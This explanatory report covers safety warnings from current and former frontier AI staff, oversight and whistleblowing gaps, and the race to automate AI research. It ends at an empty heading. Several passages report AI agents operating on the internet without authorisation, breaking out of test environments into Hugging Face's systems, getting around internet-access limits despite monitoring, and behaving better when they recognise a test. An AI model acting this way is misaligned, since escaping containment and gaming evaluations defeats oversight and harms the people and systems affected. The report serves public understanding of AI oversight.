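# Safety warnings from current and former AI-company staff, and the case for independent oversight of frontier AI

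## Why does the public depend on what AI-company staff say?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, such as those that power ChatGPT, Claude and agents that write software for hours with little supervision. Only a few companies train such models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, now part of SpaceX. Current and former staff have repeatedly said in public that safety practices at these companies are inadequate or that development is moving too fast. Thirteen signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, in June 2024. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote in a series of posts that it and OpenAI, a former employer, were "gambling with our lives". Lawmakers from both US parties responded to the posts, according to NPR's *Why are the people building the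 most powerful AI so worried*.

The frontier moves quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) named OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as examples of frontier models, but both have long since been overtaken. The report also quotes a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a possible future AI that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence usually means AI that far outperforms people at nearly all such tasks.

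The most serious warnings concern loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no clear common definition of the term in the AI literature or in other safety-critical industries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, require that the system operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An agent that escaped control for a week before engineers shut it off would arguably meet the EU definition but not the report's.

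Experts also disagree about how likely any of this is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider human extinction a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) rates the scenarios only weakly plausible but still recommends continued monitoring.

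### From training run to release

Bengio and colleagues describe the stages of building a frontier model. Staff first collect and filter huge amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to train a base model with broad knowledge on that data. In post-training, developers refine the model by rewarding the outputs they want, penalising those they don't, and testing it, repeating the process until it meets their specification. They then build a product around the model, adding content filters, web access and other tools, release it, and monitor how it behaves in use.

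While building a frontier model, the developer learns which data went into it, what safety problems turned up and how it scored on internal tests. Outsiders cannot easily find this out for themselves, because repeating the work would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Companies also use many models internally before release, and some are never released. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains why the internal version can be riskier. Companies often run "helpful-only" models, built to comply with any request, and may allow them to read private code, launch training runs or direct other AI systems. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff widely used the Mythos model during the later stages of its development (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, 2026). In September 2026 OpenAI revealed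 that an unreleased model more powerful than its Astra had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). The public learned of that model's abilities because OpenAI had a success it wanted to announce.

Outside testing may come late in this sequence. Five companies answered a survey for the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. OpenAI replied that broad internal use of its most capable public model began before outside safety tests of it had finished. It added that it monitors its internal coding agents for misbehaviour and is speeding up work on safeguards for in-house use.

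### The information gap

Developers publish a good deal, mostly in the "system cards" or "model cards" that accompany a new model, but they choose most of what goes in. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over what its system cards include about outside evaluators' findings, and that evaluators need its approval to publish pre-release results. In partial defence, it said that it checks its summaries with the evaluators for accuracy and that some government testers prefer to keep their full findings private. Google DeepMind also writes its own summary of outside findings.

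Published test results are also hard to check. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. It found that companies tend to disclose tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail about method for anyone else to repeat them. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that drop may be because the 2025 edition uses many rewritten indicators and includes new companies. But some of it reflects less disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

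Compute, the processing power available to a company, is one of the subjects AI companies guard most closely. Wan and colleagues ask companies how they divide it among the teams that build and release a model, which is roughly what an outsider would need to check a promise about safety research. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report what share of internal compute goes to running in-house models, because a shift in that share could reveal how fast AI is taking over AI research. They concede that the figure could expose business strategy and prompt rivals to speed up, so they propose that developers publish rough summaries and give the sensitive numbers to auditors and regulators.

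Incidents are the hardest thing for outsiders to see. Independent researchers reported in 2026 that a group of OpenAI's agents had been active on the open internet without authorisation, beginning in May, and that the company appeared to know about it and never disclosed it. OpenAI did not respond to NPR's request for comment. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical" safety incidents, but NPR found that the OpenAI incidents, including the July break-in at the software platform Hugging Face, fell below that threshold.

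SB 53 also partly covers models used only in-house. Developers must regularly send the state confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Kwon and Casper point out that developers don't have to include the underlying test data, and that the law provides no independent way to verify the summaries. According to Charnock and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the EU code specifies what a company must tell the public about these models.

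Every industry keeps some secrets, and there are legitimate reasons to do so, such as protecting intellectual property and preventing theft. AI is unusual in how much of the conduct that people fear is lawful until it causes harm. Reporting duties and whistleblower laws mostly apply when a rule has been broken, so an engineer who believes that a new model is too dangerous to run may have no violation to report. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) base their case for new legislation on this problem in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI (2025) similarly argued that a worker who discloses a risk to public safety deserves protection even if the company has broken neither a law nor its own policy.

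Employees are one of the few sources from which the public can learn unwelcome facts about an AI company. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places their role in a longer history of whistleblowers being especially useful when a company has information the public lacks.

### Four ways of speaking up

Journalists tend to call any insider who criticises an AI company a whistleblower. The word covers four acts that differ in who hears the concern and what that person can do about it.

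An employee who raises a concern internally tells a manager, a safety team or the board. The information stays inside the company, and the people who hear it can fix the problem or ignore it. An employee can also report to a regulator, a prosecutor or another public body, often in confidence, and that body may have legal power to demand documents. Whether people use this route depends on its design. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines whistleblowers in 15 industries between 1978 and 2020, and its findings favour programmes that accept anonymous reports, pay rewards and protect the people who come forward.

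Leaking means passing internal documents to a journalist or another outsider without permission. It gives outsiders something to check, but exposes the leaker to legal claims over confidentiality and trade secrets. A public warning need not reveal anything confidential. In his posts, Coxon gave a judgement based on seeing first-hand how fast the systems were improving. Readers could weigh it but had no document to inspect.

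One person may do several of these in turn. The Right to Warn signatories accepted that staff should first use an anonymous process that reaches the board, regulators and a suitable independent body, if such a process exists. If it doesn't, they said, staff should be free to go public. Legal protection also varies between the four acts, and a public warning that alleges no offence may have very little.

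### Who can compel what

Many of these critics ask for independent oversight, which means checks by a body that the developer does not control. Arrangements called "oversight" range from committees that the company can overrule to regulators with binding authority over it.

| Form of oversight | Who does the checking | What the checker can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety committee or board | The company's own staff or directors | A committee can usually only advise; a board can overrule or replace executives |
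| Voluntary outside evaluation | Organisations such as METR or Apollo Research, or a government testing institute | Nothing beyond what the company has agreed to |
| Audit required by law | An outside auditor | The developer must submit to the check; the auditor reports but does not stop a release |
| Public regulator | A state body | Whatever its statute allows, which may include documents, inspections, fines and a halt |

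Oversight bodies inside AI companies can see the most of what the companies do, but they are also the least independent. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers urged OpenAI to remove its leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. The reviewers could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' consent.

Outside evaluators bring a fresh perspective, but they work on terms that the developer sets. OpenAI listed METR, Apollo Research and the British and American government institutes among the groups it had worked with on testing. By OpenAI's account, even the government institutes got early access because the company granted it. A company can also drop its voluntary promises. The Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause development on their own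 if a model approached certain danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes the voluntary system as beginning to erode before governments have a durable replacement.

Lawmakers are only beginning to require audits. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that lawmakers in a few states, including Illinois, were considering annual third-party audits. Illinois passed such a law in July 2026, requiring audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

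Kwon and Casper point to other industries for examples of strong regulation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at nuclear plants with real-time access to monitoring data, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before testing starts. No AI oversight is as thorough. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to file a detailed report when it puts a model with systemic risk on the market, but for a model used only in-house, the main document is the company's own high-level safety framework. A federal bill introduced in the US in 2025 would let officials demand code, data and the model itself, but its penalties would apply only once a company released the system externally. Governments can sometimes use older powers, as the US Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its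 release, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

### Two claims to test

Sayidali and colleagues write that employees "see AI's risks first". For some facts this is almost true by definition, since nobody outside can read a failed internal test before the staff who ran it. The claim is weaker for flaws that insiders overlook. Charnock and colleagues recount that David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. Outsiders also told the public about the unauthorised agent activity that OpenAI never disclosed, but they believe the company already knew, so somebody inside may well have seen it first and kept quiet.

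People often add that the warnings justify independent oversight, but that claim needs its own premises. An engineer may be the first to notice a danger and still misjudge its size. Staff can know first-hand that a model failed a test, but their estimates of the odds of human extinction rest largely on arguments that outsiders can also assess. Even a correct warning does not establish which remedy is best. Bommasani and colleagues treat whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and public disclosure as separate tools, and a legislature could adopt any one of them alone. Advocates of independent oversight therefore have to show that an outside body would find or fix problems that the company does not, and that this benefit outweighs the expense, the delay and the exposure of secrets.

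The case for oversight could succeed even if no employee had ever complained. Nuclear inspectors do not wait for staff to complain, and Kwon and Casper point to weaknesses in AI rules that exist whether or not anyone does: it is often unclear whether the rules cover in-house models, assessments happen at fixed points while the systems keep changing, and regulators know too little about what companies run internally. Regulators need information to know what to ask for, but often only oversight can compel companies to provide it. An employee can help by telling an authority which model or incident to look into, though someone with access to the company's records still has to find out whether the warning is right.

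## What have staff said about how companies handle safety?

Staff criticism of safety work at OpenAI became widely known in May 2024, when the researcher Jan Leike resigned. Leike had led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, who had resigned a few hours earlier. The company had set up the team in July 2023 to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had at times struggled to get enough computing power for its research.

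When OpenAI launched the team, it promised 20% of the compute it had secured by that date, spread over four years. *Sidebar* (2026), a blog's chronology of safety disputes at AI companies, describes the pledge as 20% of the company's computing resources, which makes it sound larger than it was. OpenAI seems not to have kept even the smaller promise. Several people familiar with the team's work told Fortune in May 2024 that the team never got close to that share and that managers repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

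Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. In a longer post, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company had raised awareness of AGI's risks and laid the groundwork for safe releases. They did not address the 20% promise. OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team the same month and moved its remaining work to other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic to do similar research.

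### How many left, and why

Counts of the safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 vary by source. *Sidebar* reports that at least seven safety-focused researchers left within months of Leike's departure. In August, Fortune (2024) named eight, besides Leike and Sutskever. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, gave the highest estimate. He said that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety, meaning techniques for keeping a future AGI from posing a catastrophic danger, and that about 16 remained. His figure depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety, and OpenAI gave no headcount to compare it with.

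Not everyone on these lists left in protest. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had taken over the alignment work after Leike, said he wanted to do more hands-on research and that its leaders had supported alignment. He went to Anthropic and then, in February 2025, to Thinking Machines Lab, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati. Lilian Weng, who had led safety at OpenAI, also joined Murati, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Rival companies compete hard for these people, so a resignation is weak evidence of a safety problem unless the person gives a reason.

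Daniel Kokotajlo, who risked his equity to stay free to criticise OpenAI, wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time it built AGI. William Saunders left in February 2024 after three years at OpenAI, part of them on the Superalignment team. In interviews that summer, before he testified to the Senate, he said he had often asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Apollo's engineers had assessed risks carefully and built in enough redundancy to bring a damaged spacecraft home. The Titanic's builders had also put real work into safety, but they had called the ship unsinkable and given it too few lifeboats. Saunders concluded that OpenAI set its priorities like a product company.

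Both men were judging how OpenAI would act in a future emergency, which nobody could check in 2024. Kokotajlo also told the New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had tried out an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board. OpenAI and Microsoft shared this board and needed its approval before releasing a major new model. Microsoft at first denied Kokotajlo's claim, then confirmed it.

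OpenAI's own directors had made a similar complaint. Before they dismissed Altman in November 2023, they had found that he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues", including a breach of the safety board's rules. This account comes from an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, as summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* Altman returned within five days, after staff threatened to resign en masse. WilmerHale, a law firm that OpenAI hired to investigate, later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. That finding is about the directors' motives and doesn't change the fact that the India test went ahead without approval.

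### What became of OpenAI's safety teams

In late 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work by how far ahead each team looked. Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию* describes a Safety Systems team that dealt with misuse of existing models and products, and a Superalignment team that prepared for superintelligent ones. A third team, Preparedness, tested new models for catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Safety Systems is the only one of the three teams that still exists.

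OpenAI also closed two smaller groups. AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. Mission Alignment, which Gizmodo tentatively calls the successor to Superalignment, lasted until February 2026. OpenAI described the closure as a routine reorganisation and made the group's leader, Josh Achiam, chief futurist.

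Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team, moved to another job inside the company in spring 2025. Obsolete had asked OpenAI about the change shortly before the company published a second version of its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it assesses and manages severe risks. OpenAI closed the team in August 2026 but kept the framework. Its safety chief, Johannes Heidecke, has since left, and the company has dismissed three researchers over the handling of sensitive information, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*.

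A company can close its safety team and still do safety work, and there are reasons to put safety specialists inside the groups that build the models. But a separate team has a leader who can object on its behalf and a budget that others can see shrinking. After five reorganisations in under three years, even an attentive outsider would struggle to tell who at OpenAI is now responsible for the risks that Superalignment and Preparedness were meant to cover.

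### Complaints since 2024

When Brundage left OpenAI, he wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. In the same post, he said that OpenAI's leaders would probably agree, and that a company could be unready today and still on track, though people often quote his statement as an accusation. He wanted more freedom to publish, and OpenAI had offered to support his work.

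Brundage's criticism was sharper in March 2025, after OpenAI published an essay on its approach to safety. In 2019 the company had held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, while it studied possible misuse. In the essay, OpenAI attributed that caution to an outdated view that AGI would arrive in one sudden leap. It now expected gradual progress, which would let it learn from each release and correct its course. Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which was already the gradual approach the company was now praising. Fortune (2025) reported that he believed the essay favoured releasing a model unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

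The following month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. It spoke to eight people familiar with the testing, and some of them said they had less than a week to examine a forthcoming model. Testers had spent about six months on GPT-4. OpenAI said automated tests had made the process faster, and Heidecke said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can explain some of the difference, but it doesn't help much with dangers that testers find only by probing a model for weeks. The Financial Times reported that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous abilities two months into testing.

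Rosie Campbell, who worked under Brundage, left a few weeks after OpenAI closed his team. She wrote that she had been unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of so many people who had shaped the company's culture, but she alleged no specific failure. Steven Adler, who had led product safety and later worked on tests for dangerous capabilities, made narrower claims that others could check. In April 2025 he pointed out that OpenAI's revised framework had dropped a requirement to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular task), and that its list of changes didn't mention this. OpenAI said that there was no agreed way to do such testing and that its reports explained its methods.

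Adler returned to the subject that October in a New York Times essay, asking for proof of Altman's statement that ChatGPT's serious mental-health problems were under control. OpenAI had just published estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning, but no earlier figures for comparison, so readers could not tell whether anything had improved.

In February 2026, *Senior staff departing OpenAI as firm prioritizes ChatGPT development* (Criddle, 2026) reported that ten current and former employees had told the Financial Times that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the models behind ChatGPT. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, replied that long-term research still took up most of its compute and investment. The employees' account supports Leike's only indirectly, because they were talking about research in general and he was talking about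 safety research. In both cases, though, outsiders had to choose between unnamed sources and a company that had not published how it divided its resources.

Two others who left OpenAI that winter objected to particular decisions. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, resigned over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI had promised to label the ads and keep them from influencing answers, but Hitzig expected the revenue to create "strong incentives to override its own rules", as Tech Brew (2026) quotes her. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led the company's hardware work, left in March over its agreement with the Pentagon. In a post announcing her resignation, she wrote that limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons had "deserved more deliberation than they got", and stressed that she was criticising the process and not particular executives. OpenAI told NPR that the agreement ruled out domestic surveillance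 and autonomous weapons, which did not address her objection to how the company had reached it.

Mrinank Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, which studied how to stop people misusing the company's models. He posted his resignation letter on X in February 2026, during what Future Humanism (2026) describes as a week of departures from AI companies. Sharma wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and in the organisation, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions, and that staff faced constant pressure to set aside what mattered most. He gave no example, and much of the letter concerned wider crises in the world and his wish to study poetry. Anthropic thanked him for his research and told CNN that he had not been its head of safety or in charge of all its safeguards. The letter is notable mainly because Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI to build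 a more careful company.

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Detailed complaints about safety practice at the other frontier developers are much rarer. Only two of the Right to Warn signatories had worked at Google DeepMind. One of them, Neel Nanda, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers and had signed to support the principle. In autumn 2026, three DeepMind employees, Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, left after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists them alongside Joe Benton of Anthropic but does not give their reasons.

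NPR reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to have AI carry out up to 90% of its checks for privacy and social harms when reviewing new features in its apps. A former executive said launching more products with less scrutiny would create higher risks. Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new or complex ones.

Two of xAI's co-founders, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left in February 2026, by which time half of the founding group had gone. Both posted friendly farewells, while Elon Musk, who runs the company, said the exits were his decision, according to Tech Brew. Other former employees criticized the company, but only anonymously. One told The Verge that safety was a "dead org" at xAI, and another said that Musk saw safety measures as a form of censorship.

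The small number of complaints from Google and Meta staff is poor evidence that these companies handle safety better. DeepMind's staff may have less to complain about, or they may be more reluctant to speak. Google and Meta are also so large that a dissatisfied researcher can move to another division, and OpenAI attracts more press attention than either.

### David Robinson's case against trial and error

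On 3 October 2026 the Atlantic published *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken* by David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. He had been there for three and a half years, and Globes' *בכיר נוסף עוזב את OpenAI ומזהיר* reported that he led the drafting of the current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major launches. Few people outside the company's leadership would know better how it turned test results into public statements. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) asked in its headline whether he was a reliable narrator. That doubt matters more for his forecasts about AI than for his account of schedules and hiring, which he saw first-hand.

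Robinson mainly criticized "iterative deployment", OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. He told WBOI in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026) that this had worked well for chatbots. But he argued that a company that learns by trial and error will almost certainly make some errors, and that these become more serious when the systems are agents that act in the world. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, they could not try again. Robinson therefore asked for "something much closer to perfection the first time".

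Robinson supported this with incidents that the companies had already disclosed. The agents behind the July break-in at Hugging Face had got loose because of a mistake by OpenAI. OpenAI tightened its security, but later reported that a model still in training had got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff, as it should have, but failed to shut the model down automatically. Anthropic had also admitted to accidentally switching off some of its safeguards through a wrong setting. Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’* quotes Robinson calling such failures "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate".

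The evidence that these incidents happened does not depend on Robinson's word. He offers one explanation for them, but there are others. Kommersant reported that in September 2026 an OpenAI representative blamed a lack of measures for detecting misbehaviour and said that models had advanced faster than the company expected. Both explanations could be true, since a company that leaves little time between launches will sometimes find that its models have advanced faster than its safeguards. However, three incidents at two companies are too few to establish that haste was the cause.

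Robinson proposed running AI companies more like nuclear power stations or busy airports. The people who design a reactor assume that staff will make mistakes and equipment will break, so they add layers of protection until no single failure can cause a disaster. Robinson gave WBOI the example of an aircraft mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box, an error that other checks catch before anyone is hurt. OpenAI's failed shutdown is an example of one layer working, because staff received the alert, while the automatic layer behind it failed. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, he had never had a colleague at OpenAI with professional experience of keeping aircraft safe, running reactors or preventing financial collapses.

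Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* supports the comparison with aviation and nuclear power but unintentionally reveals a weakness in it. Those industries also learned by trial and error, from disasters that sometimes killed large numbers of people. Engineers also understand how a reactor fails far better than anyone understands how a frontier model might. Robinson accepted the second point. He asked for new science as well as borrowed expertise, because the industry has no complete working definition of safe behaviour and because some models can recognise a test and behave better during it. Redundancy would have helped with the shutdown failure, but backup tests are of little use if the model can recognise all of them.

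Robinson wrote in his essay that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws" and talk about culture, although Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* made his argument sound like a call for regulation. He described his colleagues as clever, hard-working and well-meaning. He thought the trouble was that people who had succeeded through extreme confidence tended to assume they could solve problems as they arose. He had considered staying to press for different hiring and habits, but he and his team were so busy with the next launch that they had hardly any time to think about larger changes. He hoped outside pressure would give the companies a reason to make that time.

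He is open to rules, however, and told WBOI a week later that government could make nuclear-style redundancy an expectation. This version of his argument seems more practical, since an inspector can check whether a backup system works but would struggle to measure humility.

OpenAI responded that it was making sure its models did not become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure". It said that it paused training or held models back when necessary, and that it was working more with outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. Its recent conduct partly supports this. In the weeks before the essay appeared, OpenAI had cancelled a model because of problems found in testing, stopped training its most advanced models and notified more than 100 institutions about rogue agents, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*.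 These are sacrifices for a company in a race, but they came after the agents had escaped, which is the order of events Robinson was complaining about.

### Which complaints recur

The complaints fall into four groups, although several people made more than one kind.

| Complaint | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | Leike on compute (OpenAI) | | Ten current and former staff on research losing out to ChatGPT (OpenAI) |
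| Release pressure | Leike and Saunders on products coming first (OpenAI) | Testers on shorter safety tests, Brundage on the burden of proof (OpenAI); a former executive on automated reviews (Meta) | Kalinowski on the Pentagon agreement, Robinson on constant launches (OpenAI) |
| Candour | Kokotajlo on the India test (OpenAI and Microsoft) | Adler on a dropped testing requirement and missing figures (OpenAI) | |
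| Culture | Leike and Campbell (OpenAI) | | Sharma (Anthropic); anonymous former staff (xAI); Robinson (OpenAI and the industry) |

Release pressure is the most persistent complaint. Staff in different jobs raised it at OpenAI in all three years, under different safety leaders and about different products, so a personal grudge or one bad launch is unlikely to explain it. Complaints about culture come from the most companies but are also the vaguest. Neither Sharma nor Campbell described an event that an outsider could investigate.

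Almost all the claims about resources and candour come from OpenAI staff, and they include the ones that are easiest to verify. Microsoft confirmed the India test, and anyone can compare the two versions of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could settle much of the rest by publishing how much compute its safety researchers receive and how many days testers get with each model before its release.

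## What have staff said about the pace of development?

David Robinson and the others who complained about release pressure mostly thought that their own company could have done better. Some insiders go further and argue that even a careful company would be moving too fast, because the frontier developers are in a race and any company that dropped out on its own would lose. If they are right, longer tests at OpenAI or a bigger safety team at Anthropic would help only a little. An effective remedy would have to cover several companies at once, and probably several countries.

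### The race argument

Insiders argue that each developer moves faster than it thinks wise because it fears that a rival will get ahead. They say that AI now does much of the work of building new AI, which speeds up development, and that methods of controlling these systems improve more slowly than the systems do. In their view, a company that slowed down alone would fall behind and leave the lead to a less careful one. Insiders often state these claims with equal confidence, although some describe what has already happened and others are forecasts.

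| Claim | Already observed | Still a prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Competition pushes developers past what they think wise | Staff and executives at several companies describe the pressure | Companies will skip safeguards they would otherwise have used |
| AI speeds up AI research | AI writes most of the code at leading companies and does a growing share of the research | Progress will feed on itself until years of advances take months |
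| Control lags behind ability | Agents have broken out of tests, and no known method makes models reliably safe | People will permanently lose control of far more capable systems |
| No company can slow down alone | Companies that paused did so briefly, while rivals carried on | A long pause by one company would put a less careful one in front |

Samuel Marks, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, gave two reasons in September 2026 why developers carry on with technology they think is so dangerous: commercial incentives, and a belief that less responsible rivals would abuse the technology or build it less safely. The commercial incentives are large. Both OpenAI and Anthropic were then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Anthropic's valuation could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with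 our lives'*. Staff know their colleagues' reasons better than outsiders do, but fear of a worse rival is the more flattering motive, and nobody has measured how much of the pace of development it explains.

Much firmer evidence shows that AI is doing AI research. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, GovAI, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26%. The paper also reports that AI systems at OpenAI routinely finish research tasks that would take staff days. In 2023, the best systems could handle only tasks that take a person seconds.

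These figures don't translate directly into faster progress, because a company that writes code faster may still have to wait for experiments to finish. The systems also still fail at some of the work. OpenAI's GPT-6, for example, could not complete certain debugging tasks that experienced researchers finish in hours or days.

### Could progress feed on itself?

In recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs a better one, which designs a better one in turn. Conitzer writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that this was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that it is "starting to happen across the industry, including at Anthropic" (quoted in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, 2026).

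People worry most about the forecast of an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress take months or less. Whether one happens depends on two opposing effects. Each advance gives a company a larger and more capable automated workforce, which speeds up the next advance. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each new advance takes more work.

Economists and forecasters combine the two effects in a quantity called the returns to research effort, or *r*. Suppose AI does all the research. If *r* is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the workforce, and progress slows. If *r* equals 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if *r* is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as *r* stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of between 1.2 and 1.9, which other researchers derived from historical data on three subfields of AI. At those levels,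 and with no other obstacle, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

But other obstacles are likely. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and nobody yet knows whether their experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data available imply that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Training runs can also take three months or more, and some tasks may be hard to automate. Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not reached the threshold for an explosion but are probably approaching it.

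People inside AI companies make bolder forecasts of when AI will take over AI research. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in *Import AI 455* that his reluctant view was that there was at least a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor without people would exist by the end of 2028 (Clark, 2026). *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the company researchers. Company staff see more of the evidence, but people who expect explosive growth may also be more likely to join these companies.

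### Why control might lag, and why nobody stops

Engineers can't program a model's behaviour the way they program ordinary software. They can train it towards good behaviour, but Marks wrote that no existing method can "robustly align" it, meaning make it reliably do what its developers intend. He added that the plan, insofar as there is one, is to build AI systems that can align their successors better than people can align today's models. But a flawed system might pass its flaws on to the next one it trains.

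Some of the lag is already visible. Agents from more than one developer have left their test environments and entered real companies' systems, including Hugging Face's in July. Dawn Song, Meta's vice-president of AI research, told the Wall Street Journal that people now need AI to monitor the work of AI agents (reported in Korean by 정, 2026, *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"*).

It is harder to say whether the gap will widen. AI can also speed up safety research, and Chan and colleagues expect the balance to vary by field. In computer security, attackers and defenders could both work at the speed of AI. AI might also help design both a new virus and its vaccine, but people would still have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to patients one by one, while the virus would spread by itself. Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have argued that more powerful models seem better at following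 users' intentions most of the time, although Nolan adds that the consequences can be worse when they fail to.

The last part of the argument is that a company that stops alone will fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses a standard model from game theory, in which two parties would both be better off if both held back, but each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does. A developer can win by racing if it expects its rival to slow down, and must race to keep up if it doesn't.

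The comparison is imperfect, because a catastrophe would also kill the winner. For illustration, a company might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it builds superintelligence first and 20% if its rival does. Racing would then look responsible to that company, and its rival might believe the same thing with the numbers reversed. If haste raised the true risk to 30% whoever won, both companies would have made matters worse by their own standards. Companies in this position have a strong interest in an agreement, if they understand the risk well enough to see it. Conitzer analyses how to decide whether to start self-improvement when another party faces the same decision, and argues that people don't yet have clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

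### From Hinton to *Pacing the Frontier*

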